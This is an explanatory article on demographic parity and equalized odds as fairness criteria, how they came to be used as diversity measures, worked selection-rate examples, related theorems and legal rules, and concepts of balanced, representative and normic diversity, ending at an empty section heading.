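# Demographic parity and equalized odds as measures of diversity, and the role of social choice theory in defining fairness

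## How two fairness criteria came to be discussed as measures of diversity

Demographic parity and equalized odds are statistical criteria for comparing how a decision system treats different groups. Computer scientists developed them to detect and limit discrimination by software that screens loan applicants, job candidates or students. Researchers have since also used them to judge whether a chosen set of people or pictures is diverse, and critics object that this use reduces diversity to a count over fixed categories. This objection often comes with the claim that the two criteria rest on social choice theory, the study of rules that combine many individuals' preferences or welfare into a collective decision. A substantial argument supports the objection, but the claim about social choice theory appears in a May 2020 summary that merged several separate statements.

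### The two criteria

Researchers use the term subset selection for choosing a smaller set from a larger pool, as when an image search shows twenty pictures out of millions or a firm interviews only some of its applicants. Suppose that 100 men and 50 women apply to such a firm, and that 60 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. Gender is the sensitive attribute here, meaning the characteristic used to sort people into groups for comparison. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the firm is trying to predict, in this case being qualified, so it is 60 percent for men and 40 percent for women.

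Both criteria can be stated with three variables: a person's group *A*, the true outcome *Y* (1 if the person is qualified, 0 if not), and the decision *D* (1 if the firm interviews the person, 0 if not).

Demographic parity requires *D* to be independent of *A*, so that the firm selects every group at the same rate. For any two groups *a* and *b*:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *b*)

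If the firm interviews 34 men, it has to interview 17 women, which is 34 percent of each group. The true outcome *Y* is not in the formula, so interviewing any 17 women satisfies the criterion.

Equalized odds requires *D* to be independent of *A* given *Y*. Among people with the same true outcome, the firm selects every group at the same rate:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *b*, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

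Suppose the firm's screening selects half of the qualified applicants and a tenth of the unqualified ones, among men and women alike. The firm then interviews 34 men (30 qualified, 4 unqualified) and 13 women (10 qualified, 3 unqualified). This satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because the firm has interviewed 34 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women. That gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

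### Origins in work on discrimination

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, discussed demographic parity under the name "statistical parity". One of their motivating cases was a credit card company that used tracking data on visitors to its website to decide which cards to show them, which could steer members of minorities toward worse offers. Parity requires that the people who receive a given result have the same demographic make-up as the whole population, so a person's result gives no information about their group. Dwork and colleagues saw some value in this and required parity in their treatment of affirmative action, but they argued that it fails as a general definition of fairness. An employer could satisfy it while deliberately choosing unqualified minority candidates, then use their record as a reason to reject the group in future. They preferred a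 definition that compares individuals, under which two people who are similar for the task at hand should have similar chances of each outcome.

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds five years later in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They repeated the complaint that parity lets a decision maker take qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, and added that it rules out perfect prediction wherever base rates differ. A firm that interviewed exactly the eighty qualified applicants in the example above would violate parity, because it would interview 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate how each criterion would affect the profit of a lender who needs at least 82 percent of borrowers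 not to default. The lender kept 80.2 percent of the maximum profit under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity. The exercise is typical of this literature, in which someone makes yes-or-no decisions about people, a record later shows how those people turned out, and the criterion constrains the decision maker. Hardt and colleagues did not consider whether the borrowers, taken together, form a diverse set.

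Social choice theory has a different history and subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry describes it as models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes, preferences, judgments or welfare, into collective outputs. Its basic tool is the aggregation rule, such as majority voting, which assigns one collective result to each possible combination of individual inputs. In 1785 Nicolas de Condorcet showed that majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If a third of the voters rank three options *x*, *y*, *z*, another third *y*, *z*, *x*, and the rest *z*, *x*, *y*, then two thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*. In the twentieth century Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings satisfies five conditions that each look reasonable.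 Amartya Sen and others replied that rankings carry too little information, and that a planner comparing social arrangements may also need measures of welfare that can be compared between people.

Both formulas above compare rates of selection, and neither takes anyone's preferences or welfare into account. Dwork and colleagues list social choice theory among the fields that have a literature on fairness, alongside game theory, economics and law, but they define statistical parity without using it. Hardt and colleagues argue from prediction accuracy and anti-discrimination law, without appealing to social choice.

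### From fair decisions to diverse sets

In search and recommendation, "diversity" already had a technical use that had little to do with discrimination. Engineers wanted results that did not all look alike. A common tool is the determinantal point process, a probability model that represents each item as a list of numbers and favors sets whose items lie far apart. Including one picture therefore makes near-copies of it less likely. Gartrell, Dohmatob and Alberdi (2018), in *Deep Determinantal Point Processes*, trained a neural network to compute the similarities between items that such a model needs. Diversity in this sense can describe any set of items, whether they are films, shoes or people.

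Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, connected this tradition with the work on discrimination. "Mathematically, fairness can be viewed as a measure of diversity," they wrote, if one measures variety over sensitive attributes instead of visual features. They called the resulting number the "Fairness or Diversity Index". It is the entropy of the groups' shares in the set, which is largest when all the shares are equal. In their experiments, they drew sets of 20 to 100 pictures from a collection with equal numbers of male and female scientists. A sampler that favored only visual spread produced a less even gender split than a plain random draw. A sampler that first fixed the number of men and women, and then favored spread, produced an even split without significantly reducing visual variety.

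*Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, let users set the quotas, so they could ask for groups in proportion to the pool or in equal numbers. It cited a finding, often used as the motivating example, that women made up 11 percent of the top hundred Google Images results for "CEO" but 27 percent of actual chief executives.

Search results usually come as a ranked list, and the first result gets far more attention than the fiftieth. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, therefore defined fairness in terms of the exposure each group receives. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes demographic parity in this setting as equal average exposure across groups. Singh and Joachims also proposed a constraint tying each group's exposure to its average usefulness to the searcher. This is closer to equalized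 odds because it allows exposure to differ when merit differs, though it compares group averages rather than people with the same true outcome.

By the end of the 2010s, researchers could describe a demographic constraint on a set of search results as either a fairness criterion or a diversity measure, and some used both terms for the same number.

### Three texts of 2020

Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) objected to this loose vocabulary in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*. They used "heterogeneity" for variety of any kind and "diversity" for variety in attributes that bear on social power, such as race and gender. By their definition, a set is more diverse the closer it comes to a chosen target for those attributes. They defined "inclusion" as how well a set represents a particular user. They argued that measures based on distance or volume capture heterogeneity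 rather than diversity, because these measures ignore which features matter socially.

Mitchell and colleagues call a diversity target of equal shares "similar to demographic parity", which places demographic parity on the diversity side of their distinction. The two are only loosely similar, because the firm that interviews 34 men and 17 women satisfies parity even though two-thirds of its interviewees are men. In a separate step, Mitchell and colleagues use rules from social choice theory, such as the average and the minimum, to combine the scores for each attribute or picture into one.

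Emily Denton and Dylan Baker, two of the same researchers, also co-wrote *Learning to Diversify from Human Judgments* (Denton, Beutel and colleagues, 2020), a short paper for a human-computer interaction conference that April. The paper begins with the research literature on diversity in ranking and retrieval. Following Mitchell's group, Denton and colleagues say that researchers in this area strip the word "diversity" of its social meaning and use it for "arbitrary heterogeneity". They cite four works, including the determinantal model by Gartrell's group.

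In the next paragraph they turn to methods that do consider social groups. They report that researchers have adapted demographic parity and equalized odds for ranking and retrieval, and that Mitchell's group has introduced metrics from social choice. They criticize how these methods categorize people. Each person gets one of a fixed number of labels, usually from a third party or an algorithm, and the method takes the labels as given. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that this has "notable utility in certain circumstances", but say that it loses the nuance of identity and that assigning people a gender in this way can do harm. They propose learning instead from people's own judgments about which images represent them.

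The third text, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of the Denton paper, appeared on May 14 and was written for a general audience. It accurately conveys the proposal and the worry about rigid categories. Between the two, it compresses the two background paragraphs into two sentences, and in the process several statements come to be about something different than in the original.

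| Point | Denton and colleagues | Montreal AI Ethics Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Which work treats diversity as "arbitrary heterogeneity" | The general literature on diversity in ranking and retrieval | Efforts to apply diversity to ranking and retrieval, with the two criteria as "some examples of this approach" |
| What demographic parity and equalized odds are | "statistical fairness definitions" that others adapted for ranking | Methods that "apply the notion of social choice to score the diversity of data" |
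| Where social choice theory comes in | Mitchell's "metrics from social choice to score the diversity of image sets" | In the two criteria themselves; Mitchell's metrics are absent |

The wording suggests how the change happened. One sentence in the original mentions the two fairness criteria in its first half and Mitchell's metrics in its second. The summary keeps the end of that sentence, including the words "score the diversity of", but drops Mitchell's group as its subject, so the phrase can only describe the two criteria. The summary similarly shifts the charge of arbitrary heterogeneity from one paragraph's target to the next paragraph's.

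These misattributions also affect the argument. A firm that checks its interview rates by gender has deliberately chosen a socially significant attribute, so heterogeneity in Mitchell's sense poorly describes what it measures, although the formula would work just as well for eye color. Denton's group does object that such methods rely on labels assigned by other people or programs, and the misattributions don't affect that objection. A defender of demographic parity who answers only the summary leaves this stronger objection unanswered.

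Such confusion is common when disciplines share a vocabulary. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) found that lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists use "fairness" for ideas that only partly overlap. They traced some of the bitter dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants for risk, to people having different measures in mind without saying so. They also noted that quantitative researchers have studied fair allocation through voting and market mechanisms as well as through statistical models. A reader who sees both kinds of work described as research on fairness could easily mistake the statistical criteria for an application of voting theory.

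With the statements separated again, three questions remain. What do demographic parity and equalized odds measure when applied to a selected set? What aspects of diversity do they miss by representing people only as members of labeled groups? Is social choice theory a good foundation for a definition of fairness? The history cannot settle the last question, because a criterion that began as a test for discrimination may still be justified in terms of people's welfare or preferences, and a new criterion could be based on them from the start.

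## What the two criteria say about who is selected

Demographic parity and equalized odds are equations about selection rates, meaning how often a system picks members of each group. Diversity is a property of the selected set, such as the share of interviewees who are women. A group's selection rate and its size in the pool determine how many of its members are selected, so we can work out how each criterion affects the set's make-up with a short probability calculation.

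### From selection rates to shares

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the share of group *a* among the people selected:

P(*A* = *a* | *D* = 1) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) × P(*A* = *a*) / P(*D* = 1)

Under demographic parity every group has the same selection rate. That rate must also be the overall rate P(*D* = 1), so the two terms cancel:

P(*A* = *a* | *D* = 1) = P(*A* = *a*)

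Each group has the same share of the set as it had of the pool. Equalized odds allows this cancellation only among people with the same true outcome:

P(*A* = *a* | *D* = 1, *Y* = *y*) = P(*A* = *a* | *Y* = *y*)

The qualified people in the set have the same make-up as all qualified applicants, and the unqualified people in the set have the same make-up as all unqualified applicants. The set as a whole is a mixture. If *q* is the share of selected people who are qualified, then

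P(*A* = *a* | *D* = 1) = *q* × P(*A* = *a* | *Y* = 1) + (1 − *q*) × P(*A* = *a* | *Y* = 0)

Suppose a training program has 220 places and 1,000 applicants. Group *a* has 800 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified. Group *b* has 200, of whom 40 are qualified. Group *b* makes up 20 percent of all applicants, 9.1 percent of the qualified ones (40 of 440) and 28.6 percent of the unqualified ones (160 of 560).

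To satisfy parity, the program takes 22 percent of each group, which is 176 people from *a* and 44 from *b*. Group *b* has only 40 qualified applicants, so even a program with perfect information has to take at least 4 unqualified people from *b*. It also has to turn away 224 qualified people from *a*.

Equalized odds leads to a different set. If the program can tell exactly who is qualified, it can take half of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else. That gives 200 people from *a* and 20 from *b*, a share of 9.1 percent for *b*. A less accurate program could also satisfy equalized odds exactly by taking 32.5 percent of the qualified and 13.75 percent of the unqualified in each group. It would select 185 people from *a* and 35 from *b*, a share of 15.9 percent for *b*.

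| How the program fills 220 places | From *a* | From *b* | Share of *b* | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the qualified, nobody else | 200 | 20 | 9.1% | No | Yes |
| 32.5% of the qualified, 13.75% of the unqualified | 185 | 35 | 15.9% | No | Yes |
| Lottery among all applicants | 176 | 44 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 22% of each group, qualified people first | 176 | 44 | 20% | Yes | No |
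| Equal halves | 110 | 110 | 50% | No | No |

Under equalized odds, *b*'s share of the places must lie between 9.1 and 28.6 percent, because it is a weighted average of *b*'s shares of the qualified and unqualified applicants. It can exceed 20 percent only if the program prefers unqualified applicants to qualified ones. For any screening that beats a lottery, the share lies between 9.1 and 20 percent and shrinks as the screening improves. One can therefore infer little about diversity from equalized odds without also knowing how accurate the selection is.

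The lottery satisfies both criteria, and in this example only a rule that selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate can do so. If *t* is the selection rate among qualified people and *f* is the rate among unqualified people, then under equalized odds a group's overall selection rate is *f* + (*t* − *f*) × its base rate. When two groups have different base rates, their overall selection rates can be equal only if *t* = *f*.

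Many people would picture a diverse class of two groups as one split equally between them. To reach that split, the program must take 13.75 percent of group *a* and 55 percent of group *b*, which violates parity by a wide margin. The split also violates equalized odds, since a 50 percent share is far outside the permitted range.

### The pool behind the set

A very uneven set can satisfy demographic parity, because parity only requires the set to match the group proportions of the applicant pool. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 applicants belong to group *a*, the other 10 belong to group *b*, and the program takes 100 people. Parity then requires 99 people from *a* and 1 from *b*, so that both groups are selected at a rate of 10%. The result is the same if the program itself caused the imbalance, say by advertising only where members of *a* would see it. Detecting that would require comparing the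 set with some population beyond the applicants. In diversity research, parity is a case of representative diversity, which is a match between a set and a reference population, in this case the applicant pool.

Mitchell and colleagues saw a loose similarity between demographic parity and a target of equal shares. The two match exactly only when the groups make up equal shares of the pool. The groups were equal in the collection of scientists' pictures that Celis and colleagues used, so their experiments could not have distinguished parity from equal shares.

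The same reasoning applies to ranked search results, where parity means that members of each group get the same exposure on average. Each group's share of total exposure therefore equals its share of the candidates. If a search engine has one picture of a female chief executive for every nine of male ones, it satisfies this version of parity by giving the pictures of women a tenth of the exposure.

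### Parity as a diversity objective

Some researchers nevertheless treat parity as the definition of a diverse outcome. Bandi and Bertsimas (2021), in *The Price of Diversity*, adopted it as their objective and asked how much merit an institution gives up to reach it. Their method starts from past yes-or-no outcomes. It changes some positive outcomes to negative in the group with the higher rate, and the same number of negative outcomes to positive in the other group. This keeps the total number of people selected constant while shrinking the gap between the two rates to a chosen tolerance. At the same time, the method trains a classifier on the revised outcomes and limits how far the average test scores or grades of the selected people may move. The "price of diversity" is the change in those averages, measured in standard deviations.

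Their main example uses American law students who took the bar exam in the 1990s. The pass rates of white and Black students differed by 30.3 percentage points, and one version of the method cut this gap to about 1 point. Among the students it counted as passing, the average score on the law school admission test fell by 0.013 standard deviations and average undergraduate grades fell by 0.005, while average law school grades rose by 0.008. The gap between men and women was only 2.1 points. The newly selected women had better scores than the men they replaced, so closing the gap raised the average on every measure, which Bandi and Bertsimas call a negative price. In two further data sets, on criminal defendants in Florida and credit card users in Taiwan, no average fell by as much as 0.15 standard deviations.

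These are averages over everyone selected, so they hide larger changes within groups. Among Black students who counted as passing, the average admission test score fell from 30.9 to 30.3, while among white students it rose from 37.8 to 37.9. The exercise is also based on the assumption that the gap should be corrected. Bandi and Bertsimas acknowledge that a difference in pass rates may reflect differences in preparation and is not in itself evidence of bias.

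A more basic difficulty is that the paper describes diversity as including people from a range of social and ethnic backgrounds, genders and sexual orientations, but its formula compares the rates of only two groups. To apply the formula to race, the researchers removed every law student who was neither Black nor white. In the credit card data, the "positive" outcome is a predicted default, so parity means that the model flags equal proportions of men and women as bad risks. It is hard to see how this makes anything more diverse. The paper measures what is lost by removing a gap between two rates, but whether the new lawyers form a diverse group depends mostly on who went to law school.

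### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long worked with a looser form of parity called the four-fifths rule. It comes from a 1978 guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) describes the rule as a relaxation of demographic parity. Parity requires two groups' selection rates to be equal, while the rule requires only that the lower rate be at least four-fifths of the higher. For the training program, this means that group *b* must receive between 37 and 52 of the 220 places, or 16.8 to 23.6 percent. Like parity, the rule ties the makeup of the selected set to that of the applicant pool, but less strictly.

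The four-fifths rule helps identify disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if the practice doesn't mention the group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) recounts the case that established the doctrine. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which severely limited the eligibility of Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful because it had little to do with job performance, whatever the company's motive. The same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work. A program that admitted 200 qualified people from *a* and 20 from *b*, with selection rates of 25 and 10 percent, would fail the four-fifths rule badly, but it could still defend itself by showing that its test of qualification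 was sound.

An employer also cannot simply discard a test to fix the ratio. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had thrown out the results of a genuine job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

The guideline itself may be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. That description fits the 1978 guidelines, although the proposal was still under review at the time of the article. The commission has also withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. In July, ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data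 collection* (2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of private employers to submit yearly figures on the make-up of their workforces. Rescinding the guideline would remove the government's best-known numerical benchmark for applying the law on disparate impact in employment, but it would not repeal the law itself, which rests on the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

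### Whether the criteria make a set less diverse

A sharper criticism is that enforcing these criteria can reduce diversity. For example, with perfect information, the training program satisfies equalized odds by taking 200 qualified people from *a* and 20 from *b*. It could instead take 180 qualified people from *a* and all 40 from *b*. Everyone selected would still be qualified, and twice as many would come from *b*, but this would violate equalized odds because the program would take 45 percent of the qualified people in *a* and 100 percent of those in *b*.

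In economics, an option is Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is at least as good for everyone concerned and better for someone. It is strongly dominated if everyone strictly prefers the alternative. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues proved that policies satisfying a family of fairness criteria are typically strongly dominated. Later versions of the paper, by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, broadened the result.

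They imagine a college admissions committee with a limited number of places. All its members want well-prepared students and all want more students from a particular target group, but they disagree about the balance. For an applicant with observed traits *x*, each member's utility might take the form

*u*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) + λ × [1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, 0 if not]

Here *m*(*x*) is the applicant's estimated chance of graduating, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight the member puts on diversity.

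The proof begins with the policies that are not dominated. Each has one cutoff per group and admits everyone in that group above it. If the college rejected a stronger applicant and admitted a weaker one from the same group, it could swap them, and every member of the committee would approve.

With two groups, there are two cutoffs to choose. Filling exactly the available places imposes one equation. Demographic parity adds one more, so some pair of cutoffs may satisfy both. Equalized odds instead adds two, because the groups must have equal admission rates among eventual graduates and also among everyone else. Three equations in two unknowns have a solution only by coincidence. The theorem makes this precise by showing that equalized odds leads to a strongly dominated policy for "almost every" distribution of traits and outcomes, roughly as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost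 never exactly one half.

The theorem is mainly about causal versions of the criteria. Admission can affect whether someone graduates, so these versions refer to what would happen if the college admitted the applicant.

| Criterion | What it requires in admissions | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Covered by the theorem |
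| Conditional principal fairness | Equal rates among applicants who are alike in whether they would graduate if admitted, whether they would if rejected, and any further chosen traits | Covered by the theorem |
| Path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness | A change of race would not alter the chance of admission through causal routes that the college rules out | Covered by the theorem |
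| Ordinary equalized odds | Equal rates among people with the same observed outcome | Covered by a separate corollary |
| Demographic parity | Equal rates in every group | Not covered |
| Equalized false positive rates | Equal rates among people without the outcome | Not covered |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, equal shares who would have graduated | Not covered, but dominated in some common cases |

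The training program fits this pattern. When it satisfies parity and takes qualified people first, it has 216 qualified participants and 44 from *b*. It cannot add a member of *b* without losing a qualified person, so no other policy dominates this one. The set of 180 and 40 dominates the equalized-odds set of 200 and 20, but not strongly, because a committee member with λ = 0 would be indifferent between them. The theorem excludes such ties by assuming that applicants' utilities vary continuously.

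Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulation in which one million applicants competed for 250,000 college places. Applicants from the target group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and their test scores. The college saw only race and test score. For each of five criteria, they computed every feasible policy that satisfied it. The five were the three kinds covered by the theorem, with counterfactual fairness counted separately, and counterfactual predictive parity. For every such policy, some unconstrained policy admitted both a better-prepared class and more students from the target group.

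Counterfactual and path-specific fairness had the most drastic effect, since only a lottery satisfied either. For the applicant with the highest chance of admission, the criterion requires that chance to equal a weighted average of the chances of applicants from the other group. The weights are how likely the first applicant would be to have each of their scores if race were different. Since no applicant has a higher chance, the average can equal the highest chance only if every value in it does. If every score is possible after the change of race, everyone in the other group must have that same chance, and applying the argument to someone in that group extends the result to all applicants.

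The simulation did not include demographic parity or ordinary equalized odds, and neither the simulation nor the theorem supports the claim that demographic parity makes a college less diverse. A reader could easily think the paper shows this, because its abstract refers broadly to "popular formal conceptions of fairness".

A case study in the same paper applies parity to a program that gives extra care to patients with complex medical needs, using synthetic records modeled on about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients. The program has room for 2 percent of them, or roughly 1,000. If it enrolls the patients most likely to have high medical costs, it takes 205 Black patients, and 758 of all those enrolled turn out to have high costs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues then imposed half of equalized odds by requiring equal enrollment rates among the Black and white patients who went on to have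 high costs. The number of Black patients fell to 113 and the number of high-cost patients to 747. Demographic parity gave the same result. This follows from the derivation above, because Black patients make up about 11.5 percent of the records, and parity limits them to that share of places even though more of them are likely to need expensive care.

The effect depends on which group has the higher base rate. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs than white patients, and requiring either demographic parity or equal error rates increased Black enrollment.

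The implications for diversity are limited in three ways. In both the theorem's main application and the case study, diversity means the number of people selected from one target group, so a class drawn entirely from that group would count as the most diverse. Someone who thinks a diverse set should mirror the patient population would prefer the policy with 113 Black patients. The theorem also shows only that a better policy exists, not how much better it is. Finally, the better policies generally use a separate cutoff for each group. In 2023 the Supreme Court barred American colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, so a college may not be free to adopt such policies.

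### The criteria as tests for discrimination

A defender of the criteria can reply that they were never meant to produce diverse sets. They came from work on discrimination, where their purpose is to reveal that a system may be treating a group badly. Yeom and Tschantz regard them as diagnostics that should prompt an investigation, and decline to offer an algorithm for satisfying them because that would be "treating the symptom rather than the cause".

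They also explain when each test is appropriate. Following earlier work by Friedler and colleagues, they distinguish the attribute that matters for a decision, which they call the construct, from the outcome on record. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its data show only who was arrested again. If the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offense, the record exaggerates the difference between the groups. A system shows "disparity amplification" if its selection rates differ more between the groups than the construct does.

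We usually can't observe the construct, so the choice of test depends on an assumption about it. For each assumption, Yeom and Tschantz look for a test that rules out disparity amplification but still lets a perfectly accurate system pass.

Under one assumption, "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ in the construct. Any gap in selection rates is then an amplification, so demographic parity is the right test. If the assumption is false, parity limits accuracy. In the training program, half of group *a* and a fifth of group *b* are qualified. If these figures are correct, no system that satisfies parity can classify more than 85 percent of people correctly, averaged over the two groups, no matter how many places it offers.

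The other assumption, "What You See Is What You Get", is that the record matches the construct. Equalized odds is then the right test. A perfectly accurate system passes it, and any system that passes has a selection gap no larger than the true gap. The program that admits half of the qualified applicants has a selection gap of 15 points, compared with a true gap of 30.

But suppose the record is wrong and half of group *b* is qualified, just as in group *a*. Whoever assessed the applicants overlooked 60 of the 100 qualified people in *b*. The true gap in qualification is then zero, but the program still selects 25 percent of *a* and 10 percent of *b*, and it still satisfies equalized odds on the faulty record. Yeom and Tschantz prove in general that equalized odds can allow amplification when the record is biased.

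The medical program has a problem of this kind. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have five or more chronic conditions. Their costs understated their needs, probably because they had worse access to care. Selecting high-cost Black and non-Black patients at equal rates would therefore not guarantee equal treatment for patients who are equally sick.

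Yeom and Tschantz consider both assumptions unlikely to hold exactly and propose a range of intermediate ones that vary with how biased the record is. Still, on their account, whether the training program should take 20 people from *b* or 44 depends on whether one believes the record of who is qualified, not on how diverse the class ought to be.

Even as diagnostics, the criteria give false alarms. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a recommendation to screen American adults for diabetes if their estimated risk is at least 1.5 percent, whatever their race. Because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11 percent) than among white Americans (9 percent), doctors following it would screen 81 percent of the first group and 69 percent of the second. The recommendation fails demographic parity and also equalized odds, because the screening rates differ even among people without the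 disease. A program could screen 75 percent of each group by using cutoffs of 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white Americans, but it would then miss some people at higher risk and test others who do not need it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that such conflicts are almost unavoidable when there is no limit on places and everyone agrees on the costs and benefits. This theorem applies to demographic parity, unlike their theorem about admissions.

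A false alarm does little damage if people treat the criterion as a prompt for questions, because an investigator who looked into the screening gap would soon find the harmless explanation. But many people treat it as a requirement. Bandi and Bertsimas train their classifiers to satisfy parity, and a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required equal error rates from the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The objections about accuracy and diversity still apply to anyone who enforces a criterion in this way.

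Yeom and Tschantz also concede that no construct can capture certain diversity goals, such as giving a group a large enough presence. The construct is a fact about each person, such as whether an applicant can do the work. Even a perfect record of such facts would not determine how many of the 220 places should go to group *b*. That requires a target for the selected set as a whole, and neither criterion provides one independently of who applied. Demographic parity takes its proportions from the applicant pool as a whole, and equalized odds takes them from the qualified and unqualified applicants separately.

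## Three concepts of diversity and the measures that fit them

A target for a selected set depends on an idea of what makes a set diverse. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour et al., 2018) distinguishes three such ideas, drawing on a review of work in philosophy, social science and ecology. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) applies the classification to machine learning and reports that people in the field use "diversity" interchangeably with "balance", "representativeness" and "inclusion".

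### Context, concept and measure

Steel and colleagues distinguish the context, concept and measure of diversity. The context is the situation in which someone asks whether a group is diverse, and it suggests which attributes matter. For example, religion may matter for a school's intake, and professional training for a research team. The concept is an understanding of what makes a group diverse, whatever the attribute. The measure is a formula that quantifies the concept, and one concept usually has several measures.

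Their example is the 2017 Vaisakhi festival in Vancouver, a Sikh celebration that drew about 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs. One could call the crowd diverse because most attendees, unlike most Canadians, were not Christian. One could say it was not diverse because nearly everyone belonged to a single religion. One could also call it diverse because the major Sikh sects of North America attended in proportion to their numbers. People who give these answers may agree about who attended and still mean different things by "diverse". The third answer also groups people by sect instead of religion, and it compares the crowd with North American Sikhs instead of Canadians.

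Many people don't choose a concept of diversity. *Position* (2024), a study of 135 image and text datasets, criticizes dataset builders for treating diversity as self-evident and asks them to define it before they measure it.

### Balanced, representative and normic diversity

A group has balanced diversity to the extent that its members are spread evenly over the categories of an attribute. Steel and colleagues call this concept "egalitarian". Balanced diversity is lowest when everyone falls into one category and highest when all categories have equal shares. The usual measure is Blau's index, where *p*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the group:

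*B* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

This is the chance that two people drawn at random from the group, with replacement, belong to different categories. With four categories, it cannot exceed 0.75.

Entropy, which Celis and colleagues used for their index, measures the same concept but can rank groups differently. A group with shares (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) scores slightly higher on Blau's index than one with shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), by 0.50 to 0.48. The second group scores clearly higher on entropy, by 0.94 to 0.69, because entropy gives more weight to small categories. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that researchers mostly use Blau's index out of convention, without deciding that it suits their purpose.

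The ethical argument for balance is equal participation. The epistemic argument is that people in different situations pursue different hypotheses and notice each other's unjustified assumptions. In a well-known model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, a randomly drawn team of problem solvers can do better than a team of the best individual performers. The members of these teams differ in how they search for solutions, so the model supports balance in gender or ethnicity only where those attributes are associated with different approaches. Studies of real teams give mixed results, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report overall effects of social diversity on performance that range from positive to slightly negative.

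Representative diversity is a match between a group's shares and those of a reference population. A simple measure is the total variation distance, where *r*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the reference population:

*TV* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|

This is the fraction of the group that one would have to replace to get a perfect match, so a lower number means more diversity.

The political argument for this concept comes from representative democracy, in which an assembly should resemble the people it represents. An epistemic argument also applies when evidence has shaped the reference population's views. For example, a journalist who gives climate scientists and climate skeptics equal time achieves balance but misrepresents scientific opinion. This argument depends on using climate scientists as the reference population, since matching the views of the general public would produce a very different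 mix.

The word "representative" is ambiguous. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes several meanings, including a miniature of the population, in which every subgroup has its true share, and coverage, in which every subgroup appears at least once. Both become impossible in a small set when subgroups are defined by several attributes. Two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a set of 20 pictures must leave out at least half of them. A miniature can also be undesirable. If a small ethnic group has only its proportional share of a training dataset, a model may learn too little about its members to work well for them.

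Normic diversity is departure from a dominant group, which Steel and colleagues call the non-diverse norm. The dominant group may be a numerical majority, a group with higher status, or both. In a patriarchal society with slightly more women than men, men could still be the norm. One simple measure is the share of members who do not belong to the dominant group. Another, used by Mitchell and colleagues, is closeness to a target that favors historically excluded groups. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe Mitchell and colleagues' metrics as a rare attempt to measure normic diversity.

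Its ethical basis is social justice and opposition to domination, and its epistemic basis is standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy. Standpoint theorists argue that people in marginalized groups are sometimes better placed to understand how power works. For example, in a field that white men dominate, a panel of women might propose better ways to stop sexual harassment than a panel of white men would. Standpoint theorists usually think such claims need to be tested empirically in each setting. They also hold that the insight comes from critical engagement with the issue, not automatically from belonging to a group.

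### One population and three committees

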